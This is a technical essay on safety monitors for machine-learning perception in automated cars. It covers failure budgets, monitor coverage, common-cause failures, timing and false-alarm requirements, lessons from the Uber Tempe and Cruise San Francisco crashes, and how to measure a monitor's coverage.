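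Suppose that 90% of encounters happen by day, when the function errs with probability 10⁻⁴ and the monitor catches 99% of the errors. At night the function errs with probability 3.1 × 10⁻³ and the monitor catches 90%. The average error probability is 4 × 10⁻⁴, as before, and the average coverage, weighted by encounters, is 98.1%. Multiplying the average error probability by the 1.9% that the monitor misses gives a remaining probability of 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. The correct figure is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, more than four times as high, because most errors happen at night, when the monitor catches a smaller share of them. If the monitor worked better at night than by day, the product would be too high. Popov and Strigini stress that the sign of the covariance is unknown, so the product is not a safe upper limit.

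They also conclude that a monitor's coverage is defined only for a particular function, or a known range of functions, in a particular mix of situations. This is awkward for machine learning, because developers often retrain the function and would like to keep the same coverage figure for the monitor.

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested how further training of a neural network affects its monitor's coverage, the share of the network's potential crashes that the monitor prevents. The network drove a simulated car, and a conventional monitor with a lidar braked when a crash was close. In the lightest traffic, further training cut the crashes that the network would have caused alone from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre. But the monitor's coverage fell from 0.76 to 0.57, so the complete car's crash rate rose slightly, from 0.120 to 0.125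 per kilometre. With twice as many other vehicles on the road, the better network alone would have caused 26% fewer crashes, but the car with the monitor had 18% more. Averaged over all traffic conditions, a calculation using the coverage measured before the further training would have underestimated the complete car's crash rate by 39%.

This car was far more dangerous than any real one, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not that it is common. The invented budget shows how the effect can arise. If retraining cuts intermittent detections from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, it mostly removes errors that the monitor would have caught, so average coverage falls from 98% to 97.2%. Using the old average gives a remaining probability of 4.4 × 10⁻⁶, but summing the rows gives 6.2 × 10⁻⁶.

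Separate rows avoid that mistake only if coverage within each row stays the same. After retraining, most of the people the camera still misses may be ones the radar also detects poorly. The rows also have to match the kinds of failure the monitor catches. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives an example in which a check against GPS position removes 80% of false traffic-light detections. That figure belongs in the row for false detections and can't be applied to missed lights.

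### Common causes

The sum holds whether or not the function and monitor fail independently, provided that cₖ is the share of the function's errors that the monitor catches. A team assumes independence when it applies the monitor's general miss rate, measured on ordinary pedestrians, to the pedestrians whom the function misses.

Suppose the monitor misses 1% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions. With independent failures, 1% of the function's 4 × 10⁻⁴ errors would remain, or 4 × 10⁻⁶. But suppose 5% of the errors arise in conditions that also blind the monitor, such as heavy rain:

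- In those conditions the monitor catches nothing, so 5% of 4 × 10⁻⁴ remains, which is 2 × 10⁻⁵.
- It misses 1% of the other errors, which leaves 3.8 × 10⁻⁶.

The rate of errors the monitor misses is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is six times the figure calculated by assuming independent failures and more than twice the budget. The monitor actually catches 94% of errors rather than 99%. Improving its performance in ordinary conditions would hardly help, because the errors missed in conditions where it fails together with the function are already twice the budget. To stay within the budget of 10⁻⁵, no more than about 1.5% of errors can have a common cause.

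Shared failures are well documented in conventional software. Bloomfield and colleagues call the correlation between failures of diverse channels a robust result, which experiments for NASA, the nuclear industry and others have replicated.

Independence remains attractive because it saves so much testing. If n equally good networks fail independently, each needs to achieve only the nth root of the permitted system failure probability, as Gottschalk and colleagues explain. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced RSS, uses this to argue for redundant sensing. Showing that dangerous sensing mistakes have a probability of 10⁻⁹ would take on the order of a billion examples, but about 100,000 per subsystem are enough if the subsystems are approximately independent. The paper considers approximate independence likely as long as missed and phantom objects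 are treated separately.

The failures must be very close to independent. If two subsystems each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ and their failures are independent, both fail together with probability 10⁻¹⁰. A correlation of r between their failures adds about r × 10⁻⁵, so the correlation must be less than about 0.0001 to keep the joint probability below 10⁻⁹. Gottschalk and colleagues measured a correlation of almost 0.60 between image classifiers. Failures should be much less correlated between subsystems that use different sensors, but confirming such a small correlation by counting joint failures would take about as many examples as testing the whole system. Testing the subsystems separately therefore saves effort only if the team has another good reason to believe their failures are independent.

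Gleirscher and colleagues look for such a reason in the pixels their two obstacle detectors rely on. They determine which pixels were essential to each detector's result, then test whether the two patterns are statistically independent. If they are, they conclude that the detectors' misses are independent too and multiply the probabilities. They leave out common causes that at least one channel can be expected to detect and report as a fault. This is better than assuming independence, but the step from pixels to misses is open to doubt, because two detectors can rely on different parts of an image and still both miss a mostly hidden person.

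### A complex function with a possibly perfect partner

In one arrangement, multiplication is sound even without evidence that the two parts fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed it from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail in no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it may contain no design mistakes. Either system can shut the reactor down.

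Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby multiply two different kinds of probability:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB

Here pA is the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. But pB is not B's failure rate. It is the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that at least one demand exists on which it would fail. The proof has three steps:

1. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
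2. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does. The proof assumes this.
3. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its design and does not change from one demand to the next. If pA is known, learning that B is imperfect therefore reveals nothing about whether A will fail on this demand, and the two probabilities multiply.

The last step is not valid when both channels are fallible. Some demands are hard for both, so if A fails, the demand is more likely to be a hard one and B is more likely to fail too. The product of the failure rates then needs a covariance term, which is seldom known. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this term by giving an imperfect B no credit.

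Assessors' beliefs about A and B remain partly dependent. If A fails in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood requirements that also apply to B. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes of failure common to both channels. With 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for pA and 10⁻² for pB, the system fails with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from C. For a function with a monitor, a similar term covers shared mechanisms, such as sensors. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability is too small to matter in practice.

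A learned monitor does not qualify. Its developers already know that it makes errors, so pB is 1 and the limit is pA, as if there were no monitor. Littlewood and Rushby hold that a single failure in the final tests destroys the claim of perfection. It is also hard to make a pedestrian monitor simple enough to qualify. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that a conventional monitor cannot be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive at once. A simple monitor could be sensitive by never letting the car move, or tolerant by never intervening, but protecting people in a wide range of conditions without constant needless braking takes sophisticated perception, which is too complex to verify.

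A radar comparison gets only part of the benefit even if its code is flawless, because an echo that matches no detected pedestrian is an imperfect sign of a missed person. Littlewood and Rushby treat this weakness as a matter of reliability, because it varies from one demand to the next. They cite American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, on which a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as specified, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays.

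The two calculations can be combined. If the monitor's implementation is perfect, the sum over failure modes gives the remaining probability. If it is not, the worst case is that the monitor catches nothing:

remaining probability ≤ Σ pₖ × (1 − cₖ) + p × pB

Here p is the function's total error probability, and cₖ is the coverage that the check would have if its code were perfect. In the invented example, the sum is 8 × 10⁻⁶ and p is 4 × 10⁻⁴. A pB of 10⁻² makes the second term 4 × 10⁻⁶, which puts the total over the budget, while a pB of 10⁻³ makes it 4 × 10⁻⁷, which keeps the total within it. Rigorous development of the monitor reduces only the second term, and a better sensor or rule reduces only the first.

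For the battery estimator, a simple voltage limit comes closer to the ideal, except for any sensor that the monitor shares with the estimator.

### Where the requirement goes when coverage is low

If a failure mode may use a share b of the budget, the function may make that error with probability at most b/(1 − c). For a share of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the limits are as follows.

| Monitor's coverage | Permitted error probability of the function |
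|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.90 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.50 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

A monitor with 50% coverage helps little, since it relaxes the requirement on the function only by a factor of two. Below about 90% coverage, the function itself usually has to provide most of the reduction in failure rate needed to meet the budget.

Late detection belongs in the bottom row because no monitor catches it in time, but the invented budget left it out. The three monitored failure modes use 8 × 10⁻⁶, leaving only 2 × 10⁻⁶ for late detections, even with nothing set aside for hardware faults and unidentified scenarios. The network may then detect a pedestrian too late in at most 2 encounters per million, although it may miss a pedestrian entirely in 100 per million. If the developers cannot achieve that, the car has to drive more slowly where people may step out.

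Where no monitor covers a failure mode well, designers can return the requirement to the function, assign it to another sensor or narrow the operational design domain. To compare these options, suppose that in the common-cause example all the shared errors occur in heavy rain and that 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ remains without further measures.

| Measure | Remaining probability |
|---|---|
| Retraining removes 70% of the function's errors in heavy rain | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
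| An additional sensor catches 80% of those errors | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The car does not drive automatically in heavy rain, and recognises it 90% of the time | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

Each option brings the total within the budget, but each depends on a figure that someone has to justify. The additional sensor must work in rain that causes both the camera and the first monitor to fail, so its performance in dry weather is irrelevant. Excluding heavy rain makes the rain detector a safety mechanism, whose coverage also has to be justified. Burton likewise treats narrowing the operating context as a design measure for cases where the other evidence is insufficient.

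Narrowing the domain can also change the budget. If the car avoids busy streets and has a relevant encounter only once in 200 hours, the same hourly rate allows a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. The developers must then estimate the error probabilities again, because the remaining encounters may be harder, such as those with pedestrians on unlit country roads, who are difficult to detect.

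### Whether the numbers are too precise

Critics can fairly object that a total of 8 × 10⁻⁶ looks measured but rests on guesses. Burton accepts that any failure rate for such a system is only an approximation. Verifying small probabilities also requires large tests. A team needs about 100,000 representative encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the network misses a pedestrian in at most 3 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters.

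A figure that is correct on average can also be wrong under the conditions that matter. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of lidar object detection, reviews work on performance targets under ISO 21448 and finds none that examines whether a target met under one condition is also met under another.

More elaborate statistics do not remove the problem. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that an authority set an acceptable failure probability and that statistical tools then compute a "definitive, auditable upper bound" on the real one. The tools alter sample inputs at random and estimate how often the network's answer changes. The estimate for each input assumes that certain confidence scores are normally distributed, after a transformation if necessary, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that this does not always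 hold. They limit the error in the average over many inputs with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 15 billion inputs for a margin of 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence. Even then, the result applies to random disturbances of the chosen images, not to the pedestrians a car will meet.

Nuclear assessors deal with the same doubt by rejecting claims of very low failure probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby report that British assessors commonly accept no claim below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, and that guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends a limit of 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. Applied to the pedestrian brake, that limit would use up the entire budget of 10⁻⁵, leaving nothing for separate errors in the function or the monitor. A team that claims a lower figure has to explain why it understands common causes on public roads better than the nuclear industry does in a reactor.

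The arithmetic is still worth doing because it puts the team's assumptions in writing, where others can challenge them. A team that writes only "the radar monitors the camera" has also assumed a coverage for the monitor and a share of failures with a common cause, but has not stated either figure. The calculation also shows which assumptions affect the result most. In the example, the share of errors that occur in heavy rain matters far more than whether the monitor misses 1% or 0.5% of the other errors, so the team should focus its testing on heavy rain.

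Each figure should therefore come with a confidence level. Littlewood and Rushby quote a rule for combining these levels from later work by Littlewood and Povyakalo: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident in a limit on pA and 90% confident in one on pB, they can be at least 85% confident in the product of the limits. In a longer budget with three error probabilities and three coverages, each at 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence in the total is only 70%.

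A rougher check is to make every figure worse by a plausible amount. If each error probability were 50% higher and the monitor missed twice as many errors of every kind, the total would triple from 8 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, and the division that passed would fail. With uncertainty of that size, the team should aim for a calculated total of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵.

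## Writing the monitor's requirements: threshold, time and reaction

The failure budget sets a coverage for each monitor, such as 99% of the pedestrians whom the camera misses in every image. To build the monitor, engineers also need to know what to compare, how large a discrepancy counts, how long it must last and what the car should do about it. A complete requirement on the radar comparison might have the following parts, with illustrative values.

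| Part | Requirement on the radar comparison |
|---|---|
| Property checked | Every radar object in the car's path has a counterpart in the detector's list |
| Threshold | No counterpart within 1 metre, for objects up to 40 metres away |
| Persistence | Three checks in a row, at ten checks a second |
| Detection time | Signal within 0.4 seconds of the object coming into range |
| Reaction | The brake controller brakes at 8 m/s² until the path is clear or the car has stopped |
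| False-alarm limit | At most one needless emergency braking in 2 million kilometres |
| Self-test | At every start, an artificial unmatched object must trigger the signal |

If the requirement leaves out a part, whoever writes the code decides it. For example, Abbaspour and colleagues' confidence check for hands-off driving has a threshold and a time limit but no persistence or false-alarm limit, so a single low score is enough to trigger the safe state.

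### How much time the monitor has

A monitor's time limit comes from the fault-tolerant time interval. An interviewee in *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components* (Malleswaran and Dinakaran, 2022), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, divides this interval into two parts. The *fault detection time* covers detecting and confirming the fault, and the *fault reaction time* covers the response, such as reaching a safe state. In the interviewee's example, a huge obstacle suddenly appears and the system has to trigger the brakes within about 20 milliseconds. A camera that takes ten images a second delivers one every 100 milliseconds, so with such a camera the 20-millisecond limit can apply only to the step from a confirmed detection to the brake command.

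Suppose a pedestrian comes into view 40 metres ahead and the detector misses them from that moment. At 50 km/h the car reaches them after 2.88 seconds if nothing intervenes, and this is the fault-tolerant time interval. The time left before full braking must begin is

t = (d − v²/2b)/v

where d is the distance, v the speed and b the deceleration. At 8 m/s² the car needs 12 metres to stop, so it can travel another 28 metres first, which takes 2.0 seconds. It is tempting to subtract the stopping time of 1.74 seconds from the interval instead, but that gives only 1.14 seconds. The subtraction is wrong because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance.

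| Speed | Deceleration | Stopping distance | Time left at 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 8 m/s² | 12 m | 2.0 s |
| 70 km/h | 8 m/s² | 24 m | 0.84 s |
| 90 km/h | 8 m/s² | 39 m | 0.04 s |
| 50 km/h | 3 m/s² (slippery road) | 32 m | 0.57 s |

The radar comparison takes 0.4 seconds to signal, and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond. This is easily fast enough at 50 km/h on a dry road. At 90 km/h, no monitor can meet the requirement, however good its software. Either the car must slow to about 75 km/h or the radar must reliably detect pedestrians at 54 metres. On the slippery road, the monitor is slightly too slow even at 50 km/h. The requirement should therefore state the speeds and road conditions for which it holds, or use a range that increases with the stopping distance.

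### False alarms

A monitor that waits for three reports in a row reacts 0.2 seconds later than one that reacts to the first, and the only reason to wait is to prevent false alarms. At ten checks a second, the monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour. If each check has a probability of 10⁻³ of wrongly reporting a missed pedestrian, a monitor that reacts to every report raises 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring three reports in a row cuts this to 36,000 × (10⁻³)³, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, if the checks are independent.

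Successive checks are not independent. If the radar picks up a metal cover in the road, it will probably pick it up again a tenth of a second later. Suppose that after one false report, the next check has a 50% probability of giving another. The 36 false reports an hour then come in about 18 episodes, and a quarter of these last for at least three checks. This gives 4.5 false alarms an hour, more than 100,000 times the figure for independent checks. To get below one false alarm in 1,000 hours by waiting alone, the monitor would need 16 reports in a row. The extra 1.5 seconds would use up most of the time available at 50 km/h. Using different evidence, such as the object's height or movement, is better than waiting for more repeated reports.

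Requiring three detections in a row also delays real alarms, because one missing echo restarts the count. If the radar detects an overlooked pedestrian in 90% of checks, independently, it has an 87% chance of detecting the pedestrian three times in a row within five checks. Accepting any three detections out of five raises this to 99%. If false reports are independent, accepting any three out of five also produces six times as many false alarms, but still only about 2 × 10⁻⁴ an hour.

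False alarms matter because the reaction to them can injure people. In August 2024 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled the software in its 1,194 US vehicles because they could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three possible causes, including a mistaken reaction to a supposed danger ahead. It lists eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that may be related. Cruise disagreed with the regulator's conclusion and presented data showing that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. It still filed the recall at the regulator's request, so developers should expect regulators to treat needless braking as a safety defect.

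The false-alarm limit therefore has to be derived separately. The example figures for ISO 21448 gave one needless braking event in 2 million kilometres, before any safety factor. At an average of 50 km/h, that is one in 40,000 hours, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ an hour. Requiring three reports in a row would narrowly fail to meet this limit, even if the checks were independent. But the limit applies to hard braking, so more false alarms are acceptable if the monitor first slows the car gently.

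### Agreeing on what to measure

These calculations assume that the team has found something worth checking, which many practitioners find difficult. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten specialists, most from companies that build driving or sensor systems. They identified 17 challenges in six groups, five of which concern monitors.

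Half of the interviewees had trouble defining metrics and limits for a run-time check. Some did not know which confidence score would indicate that a classification was right, or what could go wrong when the score was high. Four could see only the model's inputs and outputs, so they had no failure model for it. One of them blamed the supplier, who would not disclose the details.

Computing power is also a constraint, because a monitor has to share a small embedded computer with the functions it checks and can delay them. An interviewee also noted that passing each detection through a second check lowers the share of real objects that the system reports. This applies to monitors that can reject detections, such as filters against phantom objects, but not to monitors that only add missing objects.

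Another interviewee objected that safety had moved from the model to the monitor, when it should come from "the combination of the two". Heyn and colleagues agree and recommend dividing safety requirements between the model and the monitor, which they expect to make monitors faster and less restrictive. They also recommend relating confidence scores to measured performance before using them in a monitor, and avoiding contracts that hide the model's inner workings.

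Ten interviews cannot show how common these problems are. The Chalmers thesis, by two of the same researchers, adds detail from the same interviews, so it is not independent confirmation. According to the thesis, the interviewees disagreed about what run-time monitoring is for. Some wanted to check whether sensor noise stays within the assumed limits, while others mainly wanted to collect unusual scenes for retraining. These purposes call for different thresholds. A monitor that operates the brakes needs a lower false-alarm rate than one that collects training data, where even many false alarms do little harm. Malleswaran and Dinakaran also report a researcher's warning that overly strict monitors make the system less reliable, because its safe state is often to switch off.

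*Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* proposes a process for choosing what to measure. Safety engineers derive indicators from the hazards, while experts on each function derive them from its known failures. Coordinators collect the proposed indicators in a shared log, with a description, unit, range of values and uncertainty for each. System engineers then check whether the car's architecture can deliver them.

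In the paper's example, a car approaches a crosswalk and the safety engineers want to monitor the probability that it misses a pedestrian. Nobody can measure this directly while the car is driving, so the function experts suggest substitutes, such as disagreement between several networks, the weather or the time of day. They also propose signals for known faults, including a regular "heartbeat" that shows whether the computer is running.

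A substitute can be a poor basis for an alarm even if it is related to the error. Suppose the disagreement between networks exceeds its threshold in 80% of encounters with a hazardous error and in 5% of all others. With the error probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ from the failure budget, only about one alarm in 160 would occur in an encounter with a hazardous error. Such an indicator could justify driving a little more slowly, but not emergency braking.

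The process comes from autotech.agil, a German research project with about 40 institutions and four prototype vehicles. Before the project defined separate roles, it was often unclear who should specify the interfaces, and function experts felt that supplying the information was an extra burden. The paper leaves thresholds out of scope and reports finding no simple way to include the choice of reactions. A team that follows the process will know which signals the monitor receives, but must still decide when and how the monitor should act.

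### Rules that a computer can check

Ambiguous wording is easier to fix than a missing metric. *Taming Silent Failures* presents a framework called FAME, in which engineers write the monitor's rules in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for how measured values may change over time. One rule reads:

G((distance < 30 ∧ pedestrian) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](confidence > 0.8))

G means "always", and F[0, 0.1] means "at some point within 0.1 seconds". Whenever the detector reports a pedestrian less than 30 metres away, its confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. FAME generates the monitoring software from such rules automatically, so no programmer has to interpret them.

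The experiment used a related rule in a driving simulator. For any object within 30 metres that the detector classified as a pedestrian, its confidence had to stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. The detector failed to meet this requirement in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden people, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, glare made the detector lose a nearby pedestrian for 12 images, and the monitor reported that someone had vanished without leaving the area. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time, so overhead need not be a problem for simple rules.

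The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, so the true rate is below 3.6% per scenario, at 95% confidence. If a scenario lasts a minute, the monitor could still raise two false alarms an hour, whereas the limit for emergency braking was one in 40,000 hours.

In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The paper calls this a gap in the specification and proposes a new rule that the detector must never report a pedestrian as a statue. Developers can apply this rule in a simulator, where the true class of every object is known. A car on the road doesn't have this information, so the rule cannot work as a monitor.

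Like other checks on the detector's own output, the original rule also cannot reveal a person the detector missed. Its range is fixed at 30 metres, which leaves 1.3 seconds available at 50 km/h but only 0.3 seconds at 70 km/h. Formal notation makes such omissions easier to find, because a reviewer can see at once that the rule has no term for speed.

### Choosing a reaction and who carries it out

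The requirements need to specify the monitor's reaction in as much detail as its check. The main possible reactions differ in how much they disturb traffic and in who has to act.

| Reaction | Suitable when | Who carries it out | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore one output | A phantom lasts for only a few images | Tracker or planner | The object really is absent |
| Switch channel | Another driving channel still works | Arbiter between the channels | The other channel does not have the same error |
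| Slow down | The evidence is weak or the view is short | Planner or brake controller | Traffic behind has time to react |
| Hand over | A driver is present and attentive | Driver, after an alert from the car | The alert comes early enough |
| Stop | The car cannot continue safely | Fallback controller with access to the brakes | Standing still is safe at that place |

The component that carries out the reaction must not depend on the part that failed. If the detector has missed a pedestrian, the monitor has to add the radar object to the planner's list or send a command directly to the brake controller. If it sends a command directly, the requirement must also state which command takes priority when the planner requests acceleration at the same time.

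Handing control to the driver takes the most time. At 50 km/h with a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, the monitor's 0.4 seconds and the brakes' 0.2 seconds leave 1.4 seconds for the driver to look up, understand the situation and press the pedal. An attentive driver may react in that time, but a requirement that relies on this must also ensure that the driver is attentive.

### Tempe, 2018: a reaction left to the operator

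On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
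| 1.2 s | The system recognises an imminent collision and holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 s | An alert sounds, and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer |

The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). The system never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the system changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path correctly.

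Uber had built in the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression". In an emergency, the system waited while it verified the hazard or the operator took over, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. This was in effect a persistence requirement, and it used 1.0 of the remaining 1.2 seconds. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began, although she was the main safeguard in an emergency.

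The limits on braking made matters worse. The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required more than 7 m/s² of braking, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. If a collision was unavoidable within these limits, the system did not brake hard to reduce the impact. According to the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the system detected the danger. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to just under 30 km/h, but with braking that built up at 5 m/s³, the car would have hit her at about 56 km/h. A reaction requirement should therefore specify how quickly the braking force builds up as well as its maximum.

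The operator was watching a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Uber's cameras recorded this, but the company rarely reviewed the footage and had removed the second operator from its test cars. The hand-over thus relied on the operator paying attention, and nobody monitored whether she was.

The car also had a factory-fitted emergency brake from Volvo, which could have acted as a separate monitor. Uber's system switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. The brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

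After the crash, Uber changed its system to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if braking can only reduce the impact.

### San Francisco, 2023: a stop that did not last

The reaction in the Uber crash came too late, but a fast reaction can also be wrong. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped, then moved off again with her underneath.

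Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a subsystem that determines whether the car pulls over out of traffic or stays where it is after a collision. The decision depends partly on the location and apparent severity of the impact. In the reported collision, the subsystem incorrectly classified a frontal impact as a side impact and triggered a pullover.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi moved off about 0.05 seconds after it stopped and dragged a pedestrian for about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. Remote staff had video and sound from the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. The investigators found no hardware or software failure. Under ISO 21448, the cause was a functional insufficiency.

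The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman notes that this means only a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash, and the risk need not be minimal. The robotaxi was already stopped when it moved off to find a better place to stop. Koopman argues that it should have needed at least the remote staff's approval before moving again. A requirement for this reaction would set a minimum waiting time, whereas most monitor requirements set a maximum.

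Always staying put would also cause problems. San Francisco's officials had already complained about robotaxis that blocked traffic and emergency crews, and a car that stops on a railway crossing has to move. The safer default after a collision is to stay still unless the car has positive evidence that nobody is underneath or that staying is more dangerous. Cruise's software update would have kept the car stationary in this case.

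A simple check ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, a wheel began to slip, and 5.8 seconds after the impact the system entered a degraded mode. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. The check detected that the car was not moving as commanded, though it did not identify a person. One report described the reaction as an "immediate stop", but the car slowed gradually and took another three seconds to come to rest. A requirement that gives a deceleration in m/s², instead of a word like "immediate", avoids this confusion.

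The first impact also shows how tight the time limits can be. The pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane about 6.6 metres ahead of it, when it was travelling at almost 30 km/h. With a deceleration of 8 m/s², it needed 4.2 metres to stop, so it had just under 0.3 seconds to start braking, but it sent the brake command after about 0.5 seconds. The system could have had more time to react, because it had tracked the pedestrian as she stopped in front of the other car and had predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision.

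Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of the same defect once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 vehicles, which together would drive 10 million miles in about 15 weeks if each drove 100 miles a day.

### Faults in the monitor itself

A failed monitor can go unnoticed for a long time, because a working one also stays silent on most journeys. One interviewee in the Chalmers study wanted a metric for the monitor's own reliability. Part of that metric, the share of time the monitor is out of action, is easy to calculate. Suppose the monitor fails silently once in 10,000 hours on average and is tested every 1,000 hours. It is then out of action about 5% of the time, which reduces a coverage of 99% to 94%. Testing it every 10 hours cuts the time out of action to 0.05%.

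The test has to cover more than the monitor's processor, since a heartbeat can continue after the comparison has stopped working. To test the radar comparison, the software can insert an artificial object that is missing from the detector's list, then check that the signal reaches the brake controller within 0.4 seconds. This would not reveal a misaligned radar, which the car can detect by comparing the camera's and the radar's positions for ordinary vehicles that both detect. The brakes need a separate test, preferably at a standstill, because testing them by braking hard in traffic would create the hazard that the false-alarm limit is meant to prevent.

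The requirements must also specify a reaction to a failed self-test. Before departure, the car can stay out of automated mode. On the road, it has to slow to a speed at which the detector meets the failure budget without the monitor, or make a controlled stop if there is no such speed.

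## Testing whether the monitor delivers its coverage

The failure budget relies on the radar comparison catching 99% of the pedestrians whom the camera misses in every image. A self-test shows only that the comparison still signals when it should. To measure the share it catches, testers need real errors from this particular detector, which are rare and change whenever developers retrain the network.

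### Hazard avoided, hazard left and availability lost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures that fit this purpose. Each compares two versions of the same drive:

- **Safety gain:** safety with the monitor minus safety without it.
- **Residual hazard:** safety with a perfect function minus safety with the monitored one.
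- **Availability cost:** progress without the monitor minus progress with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the function alone. For a monitor that never causes harm itself, this gives

coverage = safety gain / (safety gain + residual hazard)

Residual hazard corresponds to the remaining probability in the failure budget, and availability cost to the false-alarm limit. Safety gain is a net figure and can be negative. In one of the paper's examples, a monitor for a drone's emergency landing can reject the only safe landing zone. In a car, a monitor that prevents ten collisions but causes two through needless braking has a net gain of eight, so testers should count prevented and caused collisions separately.

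The test result depends heavily on what testers count as a hazard. In a driving simulator, Guerin and colleagues had a pedestrian step out from between parked cars into the path of a car whose emergency brake relied on the object detector YOLOv5. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if detections changed implausibly from one image to the next. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and noise, and scored the monitor in two ways.

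| What they scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor catches 76% of errors under the first score, and its false alarms have little effect. Under the second score, it prevents only half of the accidents and cuts driving time by 80%. False alarms have a much larger effect in the second score because each one stops the car for the rest of the run, while in the first it affects only one image.

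The 50% is uncertain because it comes from about eight accidents, of which the monitor prevented four. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 84%. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which biases the estimate in the monitor's favour.

For the pedestrian brake, testers should score whole encounters, the same unit used in the failure budget. The monitor covers an error only if the car then avoids the harm, so a correct signal that comes too late counts as a miss.

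### Unfamiliar images are not the same as errors

Many published scores measure how well a monitor recognises *out-of-distribution* inputs, which differ from the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) distinguishes this from *out-of-model-scope* detection, which means finding the inputs that a particular model gets wrong. The scope of a model f is the set of inputs on which it is right:

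D(f) = {x : f(x) is correct}

A perfect monitor signals for every input outside D(f) and for no others. The training data do not appear in this definition.

Guerin and colleagues compared how well two monitors detected altered images with how well they detected a network's errors. The network was a small one that sorts photographs into ten categories. They built one monitor from the network's own features and the other from a separate autoencoder, then changed the brightness of the test images. The autoencoder monitor was much better at recognising the altered images. It rejected 57% of the network's wrong answers, but also 45% of the right ones. The feature-based monitor rejected 23% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones, so it detected errors no better than chance.

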